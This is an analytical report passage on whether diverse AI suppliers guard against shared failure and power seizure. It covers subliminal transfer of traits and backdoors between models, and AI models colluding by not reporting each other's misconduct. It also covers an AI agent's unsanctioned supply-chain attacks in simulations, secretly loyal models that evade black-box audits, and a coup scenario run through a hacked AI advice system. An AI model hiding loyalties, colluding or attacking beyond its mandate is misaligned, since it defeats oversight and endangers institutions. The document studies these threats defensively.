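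Correlations between pairs of models also may not show how often all the models fail together, which is the worst case. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. There could be four equally likely outcomes, in which all three fail, or only the first, only the second or only the third does. All three would then fail together a quarter of the time. But if the four equally likely outcomes were that none fails or that one of the three possible pairs does, all three would never fail together. Testing the safeguards two at a time could not distinguish these cases.

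Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and faulty answer keys could account for some of the cases. But the result suggests that an institution should count how often all its safeguards fail at once, not just how often two of them do.

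### How much a different lineage helps

An AI system's model lineage is the base model, training data and developer it comes from. Buying systems with different lineages can help avoid shared mistakes, but the benefit depends on how accurate each system is.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

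*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each of the two checkers accepts 10 percent of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, both accept 4.2 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family might reduce *ρ* to 0.26 and the joint rate to 3.3 percent. But if the replacement accepts 15 percent of false claims, the joint rate is 4.3 percent, slightly higher than with the original pair.

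Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. They used 15 models with public weights and trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. These correlations suggest that the earlier example of a 30 percent shared cause was realistic, since it implies a correlation of about 0.28 between any two safeguards.

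A better approach may be to choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and measured how well a compression program shrank two models' answers together. Answers with similar structure compress better, which may indicate that the models produce them in similar ways. Panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than other equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' outputs, which any customer can collect.

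Lineage can also be difficult to trace. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the companies. Models may also be related through shared training text, or through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues found such links across model families. They also found that a model judging another's answers was more likely to approve its errors when the two were more closely linked. A government that buys models from two companies may therefore have less variety than it appears to.

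### Traits that pass between related models

Distillation can transmit more than a developer intends. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

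Cloud and colleagues think this happens because the teacher and student start from the same weights. Roughly, the change that gives the teacher a preference for cats also slightly alters which numbers it generates. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it develops the same preference.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how closely related the models have to be. It compared each student's preference for an animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

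| Relation between teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 4 percent of students above every control, so some transfer happened even between unrelated models. It was usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two other model families, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, which may have helped them detect small effects.

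Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the only explanation. But their models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

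Models can pass on more than a fondness for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had learned the skill, but a model with a different base did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors, hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input, can also pass between models this way.

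This makes two variants of one base model a poor choice for checking each other, because both inherit whatever was already in the base. If a developer later trains one variant on the other's output, it may also pick up a trait that only the other had. Reading the training data might not reveal the trait. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers, preserving only how often each was used, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in some of their models, even though no single sequence would have looked suspicious.

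None of these experiments transmitted a secret loyalty, which would be more complicated than a preference for bears. The results on backdoors make it more plausible that a secret loyalty could spread, since it might also stay hidden until a particular situation triggered it. An institution that wants independent systems should therefore ask suppliers which models generated their training data, as well as which base model they started from.

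### Shared mistakes and deliberate cooperation

Models can make the same mistake without working together. In the 1986 experiment, eight of the students' programs failed on the same input, although the students had not conspired. To cooperate, one model would have to detect what another is doing and help it, for example by approving an action it has identified as forbidden. Tieman and Markou note that AI agents have already coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved.

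Researchers can measure shared mistakes with questions whose answers they know. Cooperation is harder to detect this way, because a model that intends to protect another could answer every test question correctly and still not report the other's misconduct. The correlations in these studies are therefore weak evidence of whether one model would report another. Two models with completely different weaknesses could agree on a plan if they could exchange messages, and two models with the same weaknesses might still report each other's misconduct.

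Shared errors and collusion also require different protections. A model from another lineage may catch an unintentional mistake, and it is less likely to have inherited the same secret loyalty. But if it has its own reason to collude, greater accuracy could make it better at doing so. An institution that has found two models with nearly independent errors would still need to test whether each one reports the other when it could stay silent.

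## Outages and intrusions that spread through shared software

Large outages and intrusions show how many institutions stop working when one supplier fails, because they expose dependence that nobody had documented. Experiments can measure how often two systems fail on the same task, but they can't measure this. Security researchers call the reliance of many institutions on the same software a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

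### The 2003 argument against a single supplier

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then ran on more than nine in ten desktop computers, and an attack that works on one Windows computer is likely to work on most of the others. They also argued that Microsoft tied its products closely together to keep customers from leaving, which made the code more complex and harder to secure. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

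Geer says in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use "monoculture" this way, in 1997. The 2003 paper still caused a dispute, and Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after it appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The argument is strongest for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Suppose each infected computer contacts five others at random before somebody cleans it. If 90 percent of computers are vulnerable, each infection causes 4.5 more and the worm spreads quickly. If only 15 percent are vulnerable, each causes 0.75 more and the worm dies out, so diversity protects even the people who still use the vulnerable software. Limiting that software to half of all computers would not be enough in this example,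 since each infection would still cause 2.5 more.

Critics reply that diversity costs more to maintain, because an institution needs staff who understand each system and have time to repair it. It also gives attackers more ways in. An institution that runs everything on one system with a 10 percent yearly chance of a serious break-in has the same chance of losing everything. If it divides its work between two such systems that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one rises to 19 percent, while the chance of losing both falls to 1 percent. If the extra work leaves both systems less well maintained and raises each one's risk to 15 percent, those figures rise to about 28 and 2.25 percent.

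Which arrangement is safer depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who needs one copy of a secret benefits from having two systems to try. Someone trying to take over a government has to control most of it, so it may be worth accepting more frequent small break-ins to reduce the chance of losing everything.

Software makers can also add some diversity without a second supplier. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack written for one computer would often fail on another. This is much cheaper than maintaining two operating systems, but it doesn't help if the supplier sends every customer a bad file.

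### One faulty file in July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its Falcon software watches a computer for signs of attack and runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small file that specified what Falcon should look for. The file required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20, and computers crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

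The fault reached so many institutions because CrowdStrike sent these files to all its customers at once. Even customers who ran an older version of Falcon to avoid untested changes received the file.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, and attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. A product can therefore have a tiny share of the world's computers and still be a monoculture among airlines or hospitals. The worm example doesn't apply here because the fault reached each customer directly from the supplier, without having to spread between customers. Halving CrowdStrike's share would have roughly halved the number of crashes but would not have protected the remaining customers.

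Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. Windows computers were also unaffected if they ran another company's security software, or were off or offline during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file. But having some working computers did not always keep an institution running. Using different systems helps in an outage only if the working one can take over the other's work. An airline that checks in passengers on Windows and schedules crews on Linux needs both to fly, so dividing the work this way gives it more ways to fail.

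Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire describes. At 15 minutes per computer, 20 technicians working around the clock would need more than five days to repair 10,000 computers. Many systems nevertheless came back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That is close to normal, since the number varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

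CrowdStrike now releases such files to one group of customers at a time, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. But customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

### One cloud behind many names

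Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. On 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the website of the UK tax authority, among many others. CrowdStrike's customers knew that they used CrowdStrike, but many people learned that they depended on Amazon only when these services stopped working.

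According to Amazon, the failure began in a program that updates the network addresses of a database service. Amazon ran three copies of the program in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and installed an outdated list of addresses. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted this one while it was in use. Other computers could no longer find the database, and engineers had to repair the list by hand. They finished in under three hours, but other Amazon services depended on the database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours in all.

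The three copies ran in separate locations, which protected against the loss of one location. But they were not independent, because they worked on the same list, and a conflict between them caused the failure.

An institution that buys two AI systems from different companies to check each other could face the same problem if both companies run their models in the same cloud region. A list of suppliers would not reveal this. The institution would have to ask each supplier where its system runs and what else it depends on, then test whether one system keeps running when the other's cloud is unavailable.

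### An altered update from a trusted supplier

In 2020 hackers used a software supplier, SolarWinds, to reach its customers. The United States later identified the hackers as Russian intelligence officers. They inserted malicious code into Orion, a SolarWinds product that helps organizations monitor their own networks, and customers received the code in routine updates between March and June. The security company FireEye discovered it in December while investigating a breach of its own network.

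SolarWinds said in a filing, reported by Krebs on Security (2020), that about 33,000 of its 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 may have installed the altered version. The hackers broke further into a small fraction of these networks. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, MeriTalk reported, while SolarWinds later estimated fewer than 100 victims in total. The company had a reason to prefer a low figure, but both estimates are well under 1 percent of 18,000.

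According to The Record, some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others had installed it on networks with no internet connection, where the hackers could not reach it. But the hackers also chose their targets, and probably held back partly because each additional victim could expose them, just as each additional conspirator can expose a coup plot.

This restraint makes sense for spies, who want to stay hidden for months, but plotters who want to seize power need to stay hidden only until they act. They could then use all their access at once and, like Luttwak's coup plotters, might need only a few hours of confusion. The thousands of networks the hackers could have entered are therefore more relevant to a planned seizure than the hundred or so they did enter.

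Incident reports show how many institutions a fault reached, which ones it spared and how long repairs took. They are good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about a planned seizure. Unlike an accident, a seizure can be timed for an election or a war. A plotter may also want to keep the captured systems running under new orders, which would be harder to notice than an outage. Repairs would probably take longer than they did after the CrowdStrike outage, because CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers and someone who had captured a supplier would obstruct the repairs. Researchers can also study only the intrusions that somebody has discovered.

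### Whether diversity still helps when intrusions are cheap

Diversity used to make attacks harder, because breaking into several different systems took several kinds of expertise. AI is weakening that protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. AISI had deliberately left a way into some earlier networks but not this one, and experts had reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

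| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Some test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no staff watched it or responded to the intrusion. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says this was like starting with a foothold inside the network. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. A smaller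 network offers fewer ways in but takes less time to explore.

All 12 runs used the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network reliably, but not how many others it could enter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones and none in the most difficult category. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty ratings may not predict well which systems an AI model can break into.

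Suppose a plotter has to break into five different systems, and each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success. With one attempt at each system, the chance of getting into all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. With ten attempts at each, the chance of getting into a given system rises to 97 percent, and the chance of getting into all five rises to 87 percent. At $168 per attempt, all 50 attempts would cost $8,400. They could also run at the same time, so attacking more systems need not take longer.

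The calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. If defenders detect the first failure and block the attacker everywhere, the plotter's chance of success falls back to about 0.2 percent. Diversity therefore still helps against cheap intrusions only if somebody is watching and the institutions warn one another quickly. AISI's test had no defenders, so it can't show how often they would manage this.

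Defenders can also use AI, and shared software makes some of their work easier because one repair can protect every customer. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But institutions have to install the repairs. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An institution that spreads its staff across too many systems may fall behind on installing routine repairs.

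Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet let it work as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Giving defensive AI agents more freedom could reduce this disadvantage, but it would recreate the guardianship dilemma, because an agent that can protect a network by changing any computer on it could also seize the network.

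AI agents might also attack through a supplier without a human directing them. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through something they trust, as the altered Orion updates did. Simulations can't show how often a model would do this in real work. But software companies increasingly let agents write and release code, which gives the agents access to the updates customers install.

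A two-person rule for releasing updates would help only if the second person could tell what was in them. SolarWinds' own staff distributed altered updates for months without noticing. A stronger check is to build the program from the same source code on separate systems and compare the results. An intruder would have to alter every system in the same way to avoid detection. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after the attack. It would not catch malicious instructions in the source code, so a company whose agents write the code would still need someone else to review it.

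## How governments depend on AI suppliers

Until 2026, the US military relied on one company, Anthropic, for the AI in its classified systems. After a dispute between the two over what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models, the military took about seven months to move to other suppliers. The case is unusually well documented because both sides had to explain themselves in court.

### A dispute over two limits

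American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they used a version for national security work through other companies' platforms. One of these was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped analyze intelligence data, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

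Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

In fall 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for ordinary staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

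Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to giving any supplier a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

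The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how Claude could be used than about any use the department was planning.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

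Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Seven months to replace one supplier

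The department could not immediately stop using software that it had just called an unacceptable threat. Trump allowed it six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove them.

*Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026), an essay in Lawfare, takes the phase-out as a sign that institutional pressure mattered more than a real security concern. That may be right, but the department also had no replacement ready. Michael said in May that he couldn't just turn on a few other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

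By 10 September the department had moved about 90 percent of this work to other models, Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work in Maven had moved months earlier. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, but the department did at least complete it.

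There were also exceptions in practice. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. News outlets soon reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were using it.

Seven months is fast for a large bureaucracy, but it would be far too slow in a crisis like the coups in Gabon or Niger, which took a day or two. A second supplier helps in such a crisis only if its model is already running in the same systems and staff know how to use it.

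### Civilian agencies followed within days

Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, withdrew it from a shared government platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, so it apparently had no complete list of its uses.

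The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also complied, though Congress gave both regulators some independence from the president. The day after Trump's post, the nuclear regulator turned down a request to use Claude. Having many separate agencies therefore did little to slow an order that reached all of them at once. An order to adopt a particular model could reach them the same way, though it would probably take longer to carry out because installing software is harder than blocking it.

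The main resistance came from the courts. By May a judge had ordered the White House, while the lawsuit went on, to stop telling agencies to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and she struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she noted that the department could still choose its own suppliers.

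The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. The court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions if it can manipulate a product to stop it from working. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, which she distinguished from a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product.

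The two courts also emphasized different facts about how much control a supplier has. Lin relied on evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber". Both points seem correct, because a supplier may have no control over the version in use but great influence over the next one. The department could refuse new versions, but its AI would fall behind.

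Cloud companies and the department test each new version before using it, mostly by giving it realistic requests and checking the answers. These tests should catch a model that refuses ordinary work, but they would be less likely to reveal a secret loyalty that affected the model's behavior only in rare circumstances.

The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. Any worry that nobody can fully inspect a model applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

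Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, but that is a small number to base a forecast on. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect.

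### Who uses which models

Michael said in May that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". By then it had made deals with eight leading AI developers, all of which agreed to allow every lawful use of their models.

Judging by published figures, far more people use GenAI.mil than ever worked with Claude in classified systems. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and by June 2026 it had 1.5 million users (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two thirds of the 3 million military and civilian staff the department offers it to.

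ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The US Department of War has cleared both for sensitive but unclassified work, including planning, logistics and administration, according to Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*. Officials have used the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). One official told Vincent that he doesn't allow staff to bring him work they haven't put through AI at least once.

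Much of this use seems to be reading and drafting. Another official complained to Vincent that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But the department was already training sailors to build AI agents in July, so this limit may not last.

### Whether eight contracts make the models independent

Michael wanted several suppliers because the leading model can change every month or even every week, and troops with only one supplier could be stuck with an outdated model. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns performance rather than protection against a takeover. Rand Waldron, an executive at the cloud provider Oracle, told Defense One's sister publication that different models will probably suit different jobs, such as programming, supply management and targeting. If each job has its own model, each job still depends on one supplier.

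The models also share more than the number of contracts suggests:

- **A common platform.** ChatGPT and Grok both run inside Palantir's Maven. Replacing Claude there changed the model but left Palantir in place, so a fault in Maven, or someone who controlled it, could affect every model that troops reach through it.
- **A common entrance.** Staff reach Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through the same portal. If they also use the same login system, an intruder who captured it could lock everyone out of all three, or pose as any of them.
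- **A habitual choice.** Gemini was alone on GenAI.mil for at least eight months, and the platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Many of them may simply have stayed with it. If 80 percent of use still went to Gemini and 10 percent to each of the others, the formula for the effective number of armed forces would give 1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5 models instead of 3.
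- **Connected clouds.** Waldron said defense officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together, so that the department could change models easily. This would shorten the next replacement. It might also create new connections through which a fault could spread.

Several suppliers' products can also run on the same model. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock all offered Claude to federal agencies. An agency that bought from all three could have thought it had three separate AI systems when it was partly relying on one model. Removing a model also leaves behind the programs that people wrote with it. Goodwin and Salem note that nobody can reliably identify these programs afterwards, so any flaws the model introduced would remain.

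The contract terms may matter more than the number of suppliers. De Bruin found that counterweights defeat coups largely because their members have their own reasons to resist. The department dropped the supplier that had refused its terms, then signed agreements with eight that accepted them. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Eight suppliers under this pressure might be no more likely to refuse than one.

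The terms cover only lawful uses, so a supplier could still object if it knew that officials were using its model in a coup. But if it could see as little of its customer's work as Anthropic could, it would probably learn of the coup from news reports.

### Where the power to decide lies

Goodwin and Salem ask who holds power in practice when government agencies run on a private company's model. They argue that decisions about how officials set up and use AI increasingly amount to policy, and that these decisions are made in procurement, where political appointees can dominate and the public has little say. Congress and the formal process for writing regulations then matter less. They add that AI may replace career civil servants, who act as a check on illegal conduct. Their example is the civil servant whose disclosure drew attention to President Trump's withholding of military aid to Ukraine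 in his first term and led to his impeachment.

Davidson and colleagues raise the same concern about soldiers and officials who can refuse, and the Anthropic dispute supports part of it. The company's chief executive and an under secretary negotiated by email over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that the obstacle to one of these uses was a company's resolve rather than a law.

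The claim that a single company could destabilize critical functions of government seems less convincing. Anthropic could not switch off its deployed models, and the department replaced them. The government did more visible damage to Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

Who has the most control over a model may depend on how much time there is. Within hours, it is the people who run the deployed copies, in this case the department and contractors such as Palantir. Over months, a developer can change what the next version does, and the department can switch developers. Courts and Congress usually take longer. In a rapid takeover, the administrators of Maven or GenAI.mil could therefore matter more than the companies that trained the models, unless one of those companies had already built a secret loyalty into its model.

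Contract records are little help in judging how much the US defense department depends on its AI suppliers. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but that figure doesn't show which tasks depended on Claude. A list of eight developers doesn't show how many of their models are running in classified systems, which clouds they use, or who can change their instructions. In user counts, someone who polishes one letter a week counts the same as someone who plans supply routes with AI every day. Constantin calls the 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil in June daily users, while Hale reports only that they use it.

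In 2026 the department switched from one model to another with six months' notice and while the old model was still running. It could learn more by switching off a model without warning and timing how long its staff need to continue their work with another.

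## Analysis of one AI system serving every counterweight

If the army, the police and the courts all rely on one AI system, plotters may need to control only that system, even though the three institutions have separate leaders.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought describe three ways AI could free a plotter from needing other people's help: open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

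With open loyalty, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him. He may not have to hide this, since a commander-in-chief can legitimately expect the military to obey. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. If war threatened, the military might deploy the robots before anyone had settled the question.

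Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty without the consent of the institution that uses it. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely person to do this is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, the executive could tell them to give the next generation a secret loyalty, and each generation could pass it on. The loyalty might be several generations old by the time a military tests a system it is considering buying.

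Exclusive access means a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. The paper estimates that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers by 2030. It divides the company's expected computing power, 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The resulting range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even a million workers would be an enormous staff for one plotter. Davidson sees a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, the next four months will bring as much progress as three years do now. A company four months ahead of its rivals could then have a lead as large as ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

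Such a lead might not last. Davidson and colleagues note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, which helps rivals catch up. But a coup takes days, so a plotter could benefit from even a short lead.

A misaligned AI system that seized power for itself could take almost the same steps, according to Forethought's summary of the argument.

### What experiments show about secret loyalties

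Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a widely available model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior is far from a coup, and it may not count as a secret loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues use the term only for loyalties that somebody deliberately caused and did not disclose.

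*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides clearer evidence. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen, a model with public weights, to encourage users toward violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only with users whose extreme views already inclined them toward such acts, and otherwise behaved normally. They encouraged harm in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

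Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with five standard methods of questioning a model. None revealed it unless the auditor knew which politician the model favored. Knowing what kind of user would trigger the loyalty was not enough. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method revealed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. An AI model that read samples of the data could identify planted examples even when they were rare, though less precisely.

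These models gave bad advice in only one narrow situation, and even then failed to give it about 30 percent of the time. A system that helped a plot over several months would need a much more flexible loyalty, which might be harder to hide. Still, a ministry that can only question a model shouldn't expect to find a secret loyalty. The developer has a better chance because it has the training data, but whoever planted the loyalty may well work there.

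### One adviser for every officer

A plotter may not need AI soldiers. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the military still consists mostly of people, but they rely on AI for strategic advice. Although several companies supply this advice, most personnel use the same system because it is better than the others.

A few senior officers become convinced that the civilian government will do irreparable harm to national security. Some of them have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools, and they break into the advice system. They make it tell all personnel at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Then they occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

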